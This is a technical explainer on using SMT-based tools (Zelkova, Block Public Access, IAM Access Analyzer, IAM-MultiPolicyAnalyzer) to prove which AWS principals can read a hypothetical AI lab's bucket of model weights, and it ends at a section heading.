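Backes and colleagues state that wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the input, though the time needed may grow exponentially. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known method solves all of them quickly.

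The pattern `*a` followed by twenty question marks shows why the analysis can take a long time. It matches every string whose 21st character from the end is an "a". A program that reads a string from left to right can't tell in advance where the string ends, so it has to remember which of the last 21 characters were an "a". That takes only 21 bits of memory, but those bits have 2²¹ possible states, or about two million, and several such patterns in one policy multiply the number of states. A program that stores only the current state needs little memory but may have to go through a vast number of states. *String Theories involving Regular Membership Predicates* (2021) proves that a moderate amount of memory is enough even for a related language that includes string lengths and joined strings.

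Real policies are rarely this awkward. In 2018, Zelkova answered 99 per cent of one million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies, translate them, solve the formula and write the answer. The questions came from AWS's normal workload, so the figure is good evidence about typical policies but provides little evidence about policies deliberately made hard to analyse.

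One reason for the speed is that the easy parts of a formula are often enough to answer the question. If a bucket policy allows only account 111 and the question is about account 999, the formula requires *p* to have two different values at once. This is impossible, so the solver can stop there, however complicated the file patterns are. Backes and colleagues report that in their experience, whenever Zelkova ruled out a violating request, the simple string tests alone were enough to do so.

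Zelkova also ran several solvers in parallel and took the first answer. In 2018 it used Z3 and CVC4, two general-purpose SMT solvers, together with Z3Automata, Amazon's extension of Z3 for regular expressions. Z3Automata converts each expression into an automaton, a machine that reads a string one character at a time and ends in an accepting or a rejecting state. Backes and colleagues counted how often each solver finished first in a random sample of one million checks that had a solution and one million that had none.

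| Fastest solver in 2018 | A solution existed | No solution existed |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 959,543 | 965,092 |
| CVC4 | 39,932 | 34,908 |
| Z3Automata | 525 | 0 |

Z3Automata finished first in only about one in 2,000 of the checks with a solution, but in many of those cases the other two solvers would never have finished. Zelkova already handled between a few million and tens of millions of questions a day, so even rare failures would have affected customers regularly. Z3 and CVC4 could also fail on questions that look easy. For example, neither could determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. None does, because the first star in `a*b*b*b` can absorb the extra "b". Backes and colleagues found that small changes in how they wrote the formula greatly affected both solvers.

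*CloudSec* (2023), which presents a policy analysis tool developed outside Amazon, timed Z3 and another solver, cvc5, on comparisons of up to 1,000 allow rules with 1,000 others. Z3 still performed well at the largest size. But each rule had at most one star, at the end, which is about the easiest kind of pattern. The test therefore shows that long policies need not be a problem, but not how well the solvers handle complicated ones.

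By 2025, according to Barnett and colleagues, the solvers were Z3, CVC4, its successor cvc5, and NFA2SAT, the string solver from *Solving String Constraints Using SAT*. Keeping CVC4 alongside cvc5 makes sense when the first answer is the one used, since a newer solver can be faster on most questions but slower on some. Barnett and colleagues also report that Zelkova leaves a pattern out of the formula if it consists of a single star, because every string would match it.

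### A first draft of o-lab's bucket policy

o-lab's present bucket policy names account 111. Suppose that an engineer had first written a draft meant to admit every account in the organisation, including any that o-lab might add later. The draft has one statement:

- **Effect:** allow
- **Principal:** `*`
- **Action:** `s3:GetObject`
- **Resource:** `weights/*`
- **Condition:** `ForAllValues:StringEquals`, with the key `aws:PrincipalOrgID` and the value "o-lab"

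The key `aws:PrincipalOrgID` holds the identifier of the organisation that the caller's account belongs to. Real identifiers are less readable, but "o-lab" will do for the example. With *org* for the value of this key, the draft becomes:

Draft = a = "s3:GetObject" ∧ "weights/" is a prefix of r ∧ (orgExists ⇒ org = "o-lab")

The policy has no deny statement to subtract, so this formula represents all of it. The variable *p* does not appear because the principal is a wildcard, so only the condition could block outsiders.

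A wildcard principal can be legitimate. An AWS example of a bucket policy for a whole organisation also has `*` as its principal, but it checks the organisation's identifier with plain `StringEquals`, so the condition would be orgExists ∧ org = "o-lab". AWS also tells customers not to use `ForAllValues` with keys that have at most one value, which include `aws:PrincipalOrgID`. The `ForAllValues` and plain `StringEquals` versions give different answers only for requests without an organisation identifier.

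## Checking whether anyone outside the organisation can read the weights

An outsider can have any role with any permissions in his own account, and o-lab can neither see nor change them. The check therefore has to assume that the outsider's account allows everything. This makes the check simpler, because a request from one account to another needs an allow from both, and only the storage account's policies are left to check. For the bucket "weights", that means the bucket policy, because the example has no access control lists or organisation-level policies.

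### A request that gets through the draft

The engineer wanted the draft bucket policy to admit o-lab's own accounts and nobody else. A request comes from o-lab if it carries an organisation identifier and the identifier is "o-lab". An outsider's request is any other request:

Outsider = ¬(orgExists ∧ org = "o-lab")

The solver has to find a request that satisfies Draft ∧ Outsider, which is:

a = "s3:GetObject" ∧ "weights/" is a prefix of r ∧ (orgExists ⇒ org = "o-lab") ∧ ¬(orgExists ∧ org = "o-lab")

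If orgExists is true, the draft's condition requires *org* to be "o-lab" and Outsider forbids it, so there is no such request. If orgExists is false, the draft's condition and Outsider are both true. The solver can then choose the remaining values freely. It might return this counterexample:

- **Principal:** a role called Stranger in account 999
- **Action:** `s3:GetObject`
- **Resource:** `weights/part-1`
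- **Organisation identifier:** none

Any AWS account that has not joined an organisation sends requests like this one, so the draft would open the bucket to anyone who signs up for AWS. Stranger still couldn't get a decrypted file, because key K's policy delegates access only to account 222. A manual test could easily miss the mistake, because a tester using an account in another company's organisation would send the wrong identifier and S3 would refuse the request.

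The faulty message-queue policy that Backes and colleagues described in 2018 lets strangers in for the same reason.

### No solution for the actual bucket policy

o-lab's actual bucket policy names account 111 and does not mention the organisation. With *account* for the account that the principal belongs to, its formula is:

Actual = account = "111" ∧ a = "s3:GetObject" ∧ "weights/" is a prefix of r

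If the solver receives only Actual ∧ Outsider, it will return a request from account 111 with no organisation identifier. No such request can occur, since account 111 belongs to o-lab, but the formula does not contain that information. The analyst has to add it:

Membership = (account = "111" ⇒ (orgExists ∧ org = "o-lab"))

Actual ∧ Outsider ∧ Membership has no solution, because Actual requires the account to be 111, Membership then requires the identifier to be "o-lab", and Outsider excludes that identifier. The contradiction does not depend on the file name, network address or time, so the proof covers every value of each.

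The proof depends on the list of member accounts. If o-lab sold its research division and account 111 left the organisation, the bucket policy would still admit the account, and Membership would be false. Reviewers should compare the list with the organisation's current records.

Outsiders might also try to take on a role inside o-lab, so role trust policies need the same check. Loader's trust policy passes because it names only account 222, which is also a member of o-lab.

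### What "public" means

AWS offers a ready-made check called S3 Block Public Access, which has been on by default for all new buckets since April 2023. With the relevant setting on, S3 rejects any bucket policy that would make the bucket public. AWS wanted customers to be able to turn the check on with one click, without specifying who counts as an outsider, so it needed a definition of "public" that could be applied using the policy alone.

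A policy can give many people access without being public, so counting them would not show whether outsiders can read the weights. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* gives the example of a policy that admits everyone in one organisation, which might mean hundreds of thousands of users and roles in thousands of accounts. The policy isn't public because the organisation controls who belongs to it.

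Counting a policy's restrictions would not show whether it is public either. Another example policy requires the caller to be a user named Alice, tagged with the finance department, in any organisation, signed in with a second factor, on a secure connection and at the private network address 10.20.30.40. The policy is still public, because a stranger can create a user named Alice in their own account, add the tag, set up an organisation and build a private network with that address.

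AWS infers from the policy whom the customer trusts, then checks whether anyone else gets access. According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, a non-public bucket policy must grant access only to fixed values of certain details of a request, such as a principal, an organisation, a source account or a private network. A policy is public if it admits any network whose identifier matches `vpc-*`, but not if it names a particular network.

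In *Block Public Access*, Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) use the name "Trust Safety" for the property that the tool proves. They translate a policy into a formula for untrusted access, and the policy is safe if the formula has no solution. Running a solver on every policy would have been too slow for S3, so the tool first computes a much smaller "residual policy" that covers only untrusted access. It can usually confirm safety from the text of this residual policy, without a solver. Bouchet and colleagues reported that the tool was analysing millions of policies a day in S3.

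Some policies still require logical reasoning to check. For instance, a policy might allow everyone to read a bucket and then deny everyone outside one organisation. The bucket isn't public, but a check of the allow statement alone would report that it was.

By this definition, o-lab's draft is public, because it lets through a request that has no organisation identifier and matches nothing o-lab trusts. Block Public Access should therefore have rejected the draft. AWS recommends turning this setting on for the whole account. If it covers only one bucket, a user who can edit that bucket's policy could give themselves permission to turn the setting off.

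Passing the check proves much less than o-lab's claim, because the tool infers which accounts to trust from the policy it is checking. If the engineer mistyped account 111 as 117, the tool would trust account 117. A stranger's account could then get objects from the bucket, and the policy would still count as non-public.

### Counting network addresses

Network addresses made the definition harder to apply. Companies often own large blocks of addresses, so a policy that admits a whole block may be reasonable. But a policy can list hundreds of blocks, and 256 /8 blocks cover every IPv4 address. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as public if it admits untrusted requests from more than 16,777,216 addresses, the size of one /8 block. The researchers set this limit after conversations with customers.

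SMT solvers are built to find one solution, and none could count solutions precisely within the few seconds available. D'Antoni and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the IP addresses into classes that the policy treats identically. Their example policy has a statement for one named account, which the tool sets aside as trusted. Of the remaining statements, one allows users named Alice from 14.0.0.0/7, one allows users named Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, and one denies everyone in 14.0.0.0/8. Users' names don't establish trust, so the result depends on the addresses.

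| Class of addresses | Size | Can any request succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | No, because of the deny |
| 15.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | Yes, from Alice |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 33,554,432 | Yes, from Bob |

The solver needs to test only one address from each class. The two open classes contain 50,331,648 addresses, three times the limit, so the policy is public.

One version of the method has the solver add up the sizes of the open classes. NFA2SAT, one of Zelkova's solvers, can't do arithmetic, so another version works out beforehand which combinations of classes would exceed the limit. Here, 20.0.0.0/7 exceeds it by itself, and so do the two /8 blocks together. The solver then only checks whether all the classes in at least one combination are open.

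D'Antoni and colleagues tested both versions on 700,000 randomly chosen policies that contained network addresses. Removing trusted access settled most of them and left 225,215 to analyse. Both versions took 8 milliseconds on average. With a three-second limit, the arithmetic version timed out on 13 policies, and the other version timed out on 7 of those 13. The headline figure of 99.999 per cent solved within three seconds counts all 700,000 policies. The other version solved 99.997 per cent of the harder 225,215.

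The method is fast and exact, but the range of addresses it allows is far too wide for model weights. A bucket policy could let any principal read the files from any of 16.7 million IP addresses and still count as non-public. An exact check for o-lab should treat all those requests as coming from outsiders unless they carry o-lab's organisation identifier.

### From "is this policy correct?" to "who has access?"

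Zelkova's comparisons and Block Public Access both judge a policy against a rule and return a verdict. o-lab can write its own rule because it knows whom it wants to keep out. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues) reports that many AWS customers found this approach difficult. Customers had to work out which criteria mattered, express them as a query and interpret the result.

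The 2020 paper replaces the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". The answer is a set of findings, each describing a group of requests. In *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, Gacek (2020) describes this as a change from the traditional approach, in which a person writes a specification and a machine checks it, to one in which the machine writes the findings and a person decides whether they are acceptable.

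The findings have to be sound, meaning that every allowed request is covered by at least one of them. They should also be precise, because the finding "everybody has access" covers every allowed request under any policy, but is useful only when everybody does have access. They must also be few enough for a person to read. Listing every allowed request would be infeasible, since there are 10¹² possible account numbers and 2¹²⁸ IPv6 addresses.

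The paper illustrates its method, stratified abstraction, with a policy about two networks, vpc-a and vpc-b, and two organisations, o-1 and o-2. It has three statements:

- Allow requests from vpc-a or vpc-b.
- Allow requests from organisation o-2.
- Deny requests from vpc-b unless they come from organisation o-1.

The method first collects the values that the policy mentions. It groups all networks other than vpc-a and vpc-b as "other", and does the same with organisations the policy doesn't mention. This divides all possible requests into nine groups, and Zelkova can determine whether the policy allows any request in each group.

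| Network | Organisation o-1 | Organisation o-2 | Other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| vpc-a | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| vpc-b | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

Reporting each allowed group would give five findings. But the top row says the same thing three times, since the organisation makes no difference to requests from vpc-a. In a real policy with many more details, the number of groups would also grow very quickly. Stratified abstraction therefore starts with the broadest possible finding and narrows it only when necessary:

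1. **Everyone.** The solver checks whether the policy allows any request that no narrower finding would cover. Such a request would have to come from another network and another organisation, and the policy denies those. "Everyone" is therefore too broad.
2. **One detail fixed.** There are now four candidates: vpc-a, vpc-b, o-1 and o-2. The policy allows requests from vpc-a even if they come from another organisation, so "vpc-a" becomes a finding. It allows requests from o-2 on another network, so "o-2" becomes a finding too. The candidates vpc-b and o-1 fail this test, and the method narrows them further.
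3. **Both details fixed.** Narrowing vpc-b and o-1 gives three combinations. Two of them, vpc-a with o-1 and vpc-b with o-2, fall within existing findings, so the method skips them. The policy allows requests from vpc-b with o-1, and that combination becomes the last finding.

The three findings are access from vpc-a, access from o-2, and access from vpc-b by o-1. The search took six queries instead of nine.

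This makes the findings slightly less precise. The finding "o-2" includes requests from o-2 on vpc-b, which the policy denies. A security team might therefore worry about access that nobody has, but it would not miss any real access.

### The guarantees and the test on real policies

Backes and colleagues define their three requirements exactly and prove that the algorithm always meets them. Let P be the set of requests that the policy allows.

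- **Coverage:** every request in P belongs to at least one finding. If F is the set of all requests that the findings describe, then P ⊆ F.
- **Irreducibility:** each finding contains at least one request in P that does not belong to any narrower version of that finding. "Everyone" fails this test in the example, and "vpc-a" passes because of requests from vpc-a by other organisations.
- **Minimality:** removing any finding would leave some of the requests in F without a finding.

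Coverage matters most for security because it means that a reviewer who accepts every finding has accepted every access the policy permits. Reviewing the policy's statements one by one would not give her this assurance, because a deny in one statement can change the effect of an allow in another.

A finding is irreducible only relative to the values that the policy mentions. For example, if a policy admits account 111, the method can report that account, but it does not split the finding into individual roles that the policy never names. The set of findings is minimal in that none is redundant, but a smaller set may exist.

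To evaluate the method, the researchers took 1,387 random policies that AWS customers were using and kept the 165 with at least ten possible findings. These ranged from 56 to 810 lines, with a median of 91. On a computer with a 2.5 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory, the method took less than 430 milliseconds per finding for every policy except one, which took 2,267 milliseconds.

For 85 per cent of the policies, the algorithm produced at most half of the possible findings, and for 64 per cent it produced at most a fifth. It had to search every possible finding for only 15 per cent of the policies, and the median share it searched was 22 per cent. These results show that the method is quick and usually shortens the list considerably. The findings are meant to help people notice mistakes they would otherwise miss, but the evaluation did not test whether they do.

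The method would stop at the first step on o-lab's draft. The only organisation in the policy is o-lab, and the draft allows requests without an organisation identifier, so "everyone" is a correct and irreducible finding. The engineer would have learned that the draft was wrong without having to think of the outsider query.

### Findings for buckets and keys

Stratified abstraction has powered IAM Access Analyzer since AWS launched the service in December 2019. For external access, the customer first chooses a zone of trust, the account or organisation whose members count as insiders. The analyser then reports access from outside it. o-lab should get these results for its bucket:

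| Bucket policy | Zone of trust: account 222 | Zone of trust: the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| The draft | Public access | Public access |
| The actual policy | Access from account 111 | No finding |

The organisation is the right zone for checking whether outsiders can read the weights. A narrower zone, covering only the account that stores the weights, is also useful because a large developer may have hundreds of accounts and want to know which of them can reach that one. A separate type of analysis covers named roles and users inside the zone.

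For a bucket, the analyser examines the bucket policy, access control lists and access points, which are additional entrances to the bucket with their own policies. For a KMS key, it examines the key policy and any grants, which are permissions that KMS stores separately from the policy. K should produce no finding with either zone, because its policy delegates only to account 222. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* also lists role trust policies, disk snapshots and one type of shared file system, so the analyser can check some other places that may hold copies of the weights. The analyser covers only the listed types, and only in the AWS region where the customer has turned it on.

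An empty list of findings therefore needs careful interpretation, because the analyser can analyse a key's policy only if that policy permits the analyser to read it. Otherwise, the customer gets an "Access Denied" error instead of a result. A developer that restricts its key policy to a single administrator role, which may seem a sensible precaution for weights, will get this error until it gives the analyser permission to read the policy.

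The analyser reports a finding even when it cannot fully determine whether a statement grants external access. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that this is meant to minimise missed access, though it causes occasional false alarms. The analyser considers only certain conditions, mainly those that outsiders cannot directly influence. A requirement that the user be called Alice, for example, would be a poor reason to suppress a finding, because an outsider could create a user with that name.

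A bucket policy can delegate access decisions to an access point in another account, whose policy the analyser cannot read. Unless Block Public Access is on, the analyser then reports the bucket as public, even though the access point may admit only one person. If it is on, the analyser reports access from another account instead. This caution makes sense for weights, because missing someone who can read them is far worse than investigating a false alarm.

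The analyser does not look inside external accounts either. If account 999 has access, the analyser reports it without checking the users, roles or SCPs there, even if no role in that account can currently use the access. AWS gives customer privacy as one reason and security as the other, because the administrator of account 999 could create a suitable role at any time. With account 222 as the zone of trust, o-lab would therefore see a finding for account 111 but not for Trainer.

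One exclusion, however, can hide real access. The analyser does not report access by AWS service principals, which are the identities that AWS's own services use, or by AWS's internal service accounts. Block Public Access also treats a named service principal as trusted. If o-lab's bucket policy let an AWS service read the weights, the analyser would not report it and Block Public Access would not block it, even though o-lab claims that Loader and Release are the only principals with access. Such a permission can matter because a service acts for many customers. Unless the policy limits whose behalf the service can act on, an outsider might be able to direct it to o-lab's bucket.

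o-lab's own query does not have this gap. A service principal does not carry o-lab's organisation identifier, so Outsider includes it, and the solver would return its request as a counterexample. The actual bucket policy names no service, which is why the query on it has no solution.

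## Listing the insiders who can read the bucket

The check for outsiders assumed that an outsider's own account allows everything. For insiders, the same assumption would list every role in account 111 as a reader, including roles with no storage permissions. o-lab can see its own roles' policies, so it can produce a more accurate list, but to do so it must combine several policies the way AWS's authorisation engine does.

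### Why separate yes-or-no answers are not enough

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time. Barnett and colleagues show why two policies can't be handled by running Zelkova on each and counting a request as allowed if both answers are yes. In their example, a role called Ace asks for an object from a bucket called Photo. Ace belongs to account 111 and Photo to account 222, so Ace, like o-lab's Trainer, is asking for an object from another account's bucket.

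| Case | Ace's own policy | Bucket policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Allows account 111 | Denied |
| B | Allows the request | None | Denied |
| C | Allows the request | Allows account 111 | Allowed |

Zelkova translates the bucket policy in Cases A and C as follows:

p = "111" ∧ a = "s3:GetObject"

The principal in Ace's request is "111/Ace". That is a different string from "111", so the formula is false and Zelkova finds that the bucket policy does not allow the request. A tool that required both the bucket policy and the policy on Ace to allow the request would deny it in Case C. AWS allows it, because a bucket policy that names an account lets the account's administrator pass the access on, and the administrator has done so through the policy on Ace.

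No other way of combining the two answers would work either. In both Case B and Case C, the answer is yes for Ace's own policy and no for the bucket policy, but AWS denies the request in Case B and allows it in Case C. Counting a request as allowed if either answer is yes would therefore get Case B wrong. For model weights, requiring two yeses is the more dangerous mistake, because it leaves insiders who can read the weights off the list.

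A yes-or-no answer also hides the difference between a policy that doesn't mention a request and one that explicitly denies it. Suppose a bucket policy allows a role in the bucket's own account. If the role's policy doesn't mention the bucket, AWS allows the request. If the role's policy has a deny statement for the bucket, AWS denies it. Zelkova's answer for the role's policy is no in both cases.

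### Evaluating the bucket policy twice

AWS does not publish the code of its authorisation engine, but Barnett and colleagues give a simplified version of the part that handles Ace's request. Each evaluation of a policy has one of three outcomes. The policy allows the request, explicitly denies it, or implicitly denies it because no statement matches. The algorithm works like this:

1. Evaluate the bucket policy for Ace's request.
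2. Evaluate the bucket policy again, with account 111 as the principal instead of Ace.
3. Evaluate Ace's own policy for Ace's request.
4. If any of these evaluations gives an explicit deny, deny the request.
5. Otherwise, allow the request if Ace's own policy allows it and the bucket policy allows either Ace or account 111.

Let I(Ace) mean that Ace's identity-based policy allows the request, and let R(Ace) and R(111) mean that the resource-based policy on the bucket allows it for Ace and for the account. If there is no explicit deny, the rule is:

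Allowed = I(Ace) ∧ (R(Ace) ∨ R(111))

In Case A, I(Ace) is false. In Case B, R(Ace) and R(111) are both false. In Case C, I(Ace) and R(111) are true, so the request succeeds.

R(111) represents delegation, which lets the owner of a bucket share it with another team without knowing which roles the team has. An account can delegate only the access it has. For example, Trainer's policy covers any object, but the grant to account 111 covers only the bucket "weights", so Trainer gets no access to any other bucket in account 222. The drawback is that the administrator of account 111 can add readers without any change to the bucket policy, by giving another role the same permission as Trainer.

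### How IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer builds the formula

The algorithm decides one request at a time. To reason about all requests, Barnett and colleagues built IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, which turns the same rules into a formula for an SMT solver. They did not translate the engine's code directly, because it was written for speed and the resulting formulas would have been too hard to analyse. A model based on AWS's documentation would have been hard to test, because the documentation was too far removed from the code.

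Their solution is a small modelling language in which each line of the model corresponds to a line of the engine's code. The language has definitions, the logical operators "and", "or" and "not", and three special tests:

- `EvalCtx` tests whether a policy gives a particular outcome for a particular principal, action and resource. Zelkova supplies the formula for this test.
- `PrHasArn` tests whether the principal making the request has a particular Amazon Resource Name, the full name that AWS gives each identity and resource.
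- `ActPrHasType` tests whether that principal is of a particular type, such as a root user, a user or a role.

The program for Case C defines three conditions:

- **AllowI:** the principal is 111/Ace, and its own policy allows the request.
- **AllowR:** the bucket policy allows the request with 111/Ace as the principal.
- **AllowDelegateR:** the principal is a role or a user, and the bucket policy allows the request with 111 as the principal.

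The result is AllowI ∧ (AllowR ∨ AllowDelegateR), which matches the rule above. The tool then replaces each policy evaluation with Zelkova's formula. Without the parts that are always true, the program for Case C becomes:

a = "s3:GetObject" ∧ r matches "Photo/*" ∧ (("111/Ace" = "111" ∧ a = "s3:GetObject") ∨ ("111" = "111" ∧ a = "s3:GetObject"))

The direct grant fails because "111/Ace" does not equal "111". The delegated grant works for any request to get an object whose name starts with "Photo/", because "111" equals "111".

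The principal changes between the two evaluations of the bucket policy, but the action and the resource must stay the same throughout the formula. Suppose Trainer's own policy covered only files under `weights/logs/` and the bucket policy shared only files under `weights/models/`, so Trainer could read nothing. If the two policies' formulas had separate resource variables, the solver could choose a log file for one and a model file for the other, and wrongly report that Trainer had access. IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer avoids this by sharing the variables between Zelkova's formulas.

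The principal can also be a variable, so a query does not have to name a role in advance. The full model has separate rules for each type of principal because delegation can take more than one step. For instance, when a program works under a role, its requests come from a temporary session of that role, and the permission has to pass from the account to the role and then to the session.

### How the other policies narrow the list

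A cross-account request also has to get past any limits on the role and the bucket. Again assuming that there is no explicit deny, the rule becomes:

Allowed = I(role) ∧ (R(role) ∨ R(account)) ∧ Boundary ∧ SCP ∧ RCP

Boundary, SCP and RCP stand for the permissions boundary on the role, the SCPs on the role's account and the RCPs on the bucket's account. If a limit doesn't exist, its term in the formula is true.

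o-lab has none of these limits at present, but it could use any of them to keep Trainer away from the bucket. They differ in how many other roles they affect.

| New limit | Who can no longer get the weights | Effect on a new role in account 111 |
|---|---|---|
| A permissions boundary on Trainer that allows no access to "weights" | Trainer | None |
| An SCP on account 111 that denies access to "weights" | Every role in account 111 | Blocks it |
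| An RCP on account 222 that denies access to "weights" except to Loader and Release | Every role except Loader and Release | Blocks it |

The RCP best fits o-lab's claim because it applies the approved set directly to the bucket. An SCP on account 222 would not affect Trainer, since it restricts only the identities in that account.

Within one account, an allow in either policy is enough. With no explicit deny and no limits, the rule is:

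Allowed = I(role) ∨ R(role)

R(role) is true only if the bucket policy's allow applies to the role itself. Naming account 222 in the bucket policy would only delegate access to the account, and each role would still need an allow in its own policy. An analyser that treated the account's name as shorthand for all of its roles would wrongly report Pipeline and KeyAdmin as readers in this example.

A wildcard, however, matches each role directly. o-lab's draft bucket policy had `*` as its principal and a condition that every role in the organisation meets. Pipeline and KeyAdmin have no storage permissions of their own, but under the draft they could have fetched the weight files. All five roles would have had access to the bucket, along with the strangers that the outsider check found.

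### The three readers of the bucket "weights"

o-lab's actual bucket policy names only account 111. Applying the rules to the five roles gives three readers.

| Role | Own policy allows it | Bucket policy allows the role | Bucket policy allows its account | Can get the weight files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loader (222) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Release (222) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Pipeline (222) | No | No | No | No |
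| KeyAdmin (222) | No | No | No | No |
| Trainer (111) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Trainer gets in through the combination of its own broad policy and the grant to account 111.

Five roles are few enough to check by hand. For a larger organisation, an analyst could have the solver find the readers. Let Reader be the formula for a request that gets an object from "weights" under all these policies. The analyst first asks for a reader outside the approved set:

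Reader ∧ p ≠ "222/Loader" ∧ p ≠ "222/Release"

The solver returns a counterexample, such as a request from 111/Trainer for `weights/part-1`. The analyst then adds p ≠ "111/Trainer" and runs the query again. The solver now finds no solution, so Loader, Release and Trainer are the only insiders who can get the files, apart from the root users that the example leaves out. The check for outsiders has already shown that no outsider can.

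The analysis can miss insiders if the collection of policies is incomplete. If o-lab had collected role policies from account 222 alone, the formula would not have included Trainer's policy, and the analysis would have missed Trainer.

Trainer is not in the approved set, and an administrator could easily overlook it because the bucket policy doesn't mention Trainer and Trainer's policy doesn't mention "weights". Trainer can read the bucket only because the bucket policy admits account 111 and Trainer's own broad policy lets it use that grant.

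o-lab's claim is false only if Trainer can also decrypt the files. Even if Trainer can't decrypt them, o-lab should remove the grant to account 111 or justify it, because while the grant remains, the key is all that keeps an unapproved role from the weights.

### Amazon's tool for sensitive data

Amazon already uses this kind of analysis to list everyone who can reach certain data. It sometimes stores highly sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records, and only a few applications should be able to use it. Barnett and colleagues describe a security tool that regularly uses IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer to list the principals that have permission to access this data. The analysis covers the principals' own policies, the policies on the data and any organisation-level policies.

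This is the closest published precedent for a bucket of model weights. In both cases, a company has valuable data, wants very few readers and needs to find every access route its policies allow. However, the published account does not give the number of resources or principals the tool covers, or how often the tool has found access that Amazon did not intend.

Amazon also uses IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer internally in two less similar ways. One tool checks that proposed changes to the company's SCPs neither permit forbidden access nor cut off applications that need access. Another service sets up resources in customers' accounts, and first checks whether the customers' policies would block any of the steps. Altogether, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer was handling about two million requests a week in 2025.

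The tool's median response time was 182 milliseconds in a random sample of one million requests, and it answered 99 per cent of them within 349 milliseconds. These requests came from several services, so the figures describe Amazon's normal workload, not just the search for readers of sensitive data.

Barnett and colleagues also ran 3,819 requests from the security tool through both IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer and the tool's previous system. The previous system merged several policies into one and gave the result to Zelkova, with shortcuts designed for that task. The two systems agreed on every request. IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer took about 100 milliseconds longer on average, or 1.31 times as long. For 99 per cent of requests, the extra time was at most 332 milliseconds.

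The security team switched despite the delay, partly because the researchers had tested the new model against the authorisation engine. The agreement between the two systems is weak evidence about delegation, however, because the 3,819 requests involved only identity-based policies and SCPs. None tested how a bucket policy and a role's policy work together, which is how Trainer gets access. After the switch, the security tool was able to analyse resource-based policies too.

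### Internal-access findings for AWS customers

AWS customers can get a similar list from IAM Access Analyzer, which gained internal access analysers on 16 June 2025, according to AWS's *Document history for IAM*. Barnett and colleagues wrote that they were building customer tools on IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer to show who has access to what, so the new analysers probably use it. AWS mentioned only "automated reasoning" when it announced the feature, without naming the underlying tool.

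The customer chooses the resources to monitor, and the analyser produces a finding for each user or role that can access them. AWS says the analyser evaluates identity-based and resource-based policies, SCPs, RCPs and permissions boundaries. Each finding lists the actions the user or role can take and the conditions on them, including the effect of any SCPs and RCPs. A reader could therefore tell a role that can only list file names from one that can download the files.

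The zone of trust determines which roles the analyser considers. If the zone is one account, internal findings cover only the roles in that account. o-lab should get these results for the actual bucket policy:

| Zone of trust | Internal findings | External findings |
|---|---|---|
| Account 222 | Loader, Release | Account 111 |
| The organisation | Loader, Release, Trainer | None |

Both rows cover all the access, but only the organisation-wide analysis identifies Trainer. A team that controls only the storage account would have to ask the research team which of its roles can use the grant. Only an organisation's management account, or an account it has appointed as administrator, can run the wider analysis.

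IAM Access Analyzer's internal findings cover users and roles, and its external findings leave out AWS's own services, so a grant to one of those services would appear in neither list. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* therefore slightly overstates the coverage when it says that internal and external findings with the same zone of trust together give a comprehensive analysis of all possible access to a resource. o-lab would also have to check its root users separately.

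The analyser supports far fewer resource types for internal findings than for external ones. AWS lists two kinds of S3 bucket, two kinds of database snapshot, and the tables and streams of DynamoDB, a database service. One of the bucket types, the directory bucket, is meant for work that needs fast storage, so it may well hold weights. The list omits disk snapshots, shared file systems and encryption keys. A developer that keeps copies of its weights on disks or file systems needs another way to find the insiders who can read them.

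AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer internal access analyzer* explains that a customer can select a whole bucket but not a single file or folder. If a bucket held both weights and training logs, the findings would mix those who can read the weights with those who can read the logs, and someone would have to separate them using the details of each finding. Giving the weights their own bucket is simpler.

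The analyser cannot produce internal findings for an organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles combined. Roles used only by software count towards this limit, so a company can exceed it with far fewer employees. Such a company might avoid this by putting the accounts that hold the weights in a separate, much smaller organisation. The analyser would then treat accounts in the main organisation as outsiders and report any access they had as an external finding.

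External findings are free. Internal findings cost $9 per resource per month, according to h-ashisan (2025), *Tokyo_reInforce_2025_recap_iam_access_analyzer*, a set of slides about testing the feature that cites AWS's pricing page. At that rate, monitoring o-lab's bucket would cost $108 a year, which is trivial for anyone who can afford to train a frontier model. Monitoring every bucket in a company with a thousand of them would cost $108,000 a year, but the analyser would then include new buckets automatically, so it might find a copy of the weights that nobody had reported.

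Internal analysis costs more partly because it takes much more computing. An external check can start from the policy on the resource, while an internal one has to consider every user and role in the zone of trust. If each role took one query at IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer's median speed, checking 70,000 roles against one bucket would take about three and a half hours of computing, though several machines could share the work. Jeremiah Dunham, who leads the team that builds IAM Access Analyzer, advised customers to use internal analysis only for their most critical resources, according to Kazuya's automatic transcript of Dunham's talk, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. He described these as resources that very few people or roles should be able to access, which fits model weights.

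A real company's first list is likely to be much longer than o-lab's. h-ashisan found that the analyser reports a lot of access unless the policies on both the resources and the roles are quite strict. Service-linked roles, which AWS services own and use inside a customer's account, also produced many findings. A customer can create rules that archive expected findings. For weights, these rules should match the exact names in the approved set, because a rule that archives every name containing "admin" could hide an unapproved reader. If o-lab archived only the findings for Loader and Release, Trainer would stay on the active list.

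The feature has changed little since its launch. In July 2025, AWS extended it to GovCloud, its separate regions for US government work (AWS, 2025). AWS's document history, which runs to May 2026, lists no later change to internal analysers, and the limit of 70,000 principals was still in place in July 2026.

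## Adding the decryption key to the proof

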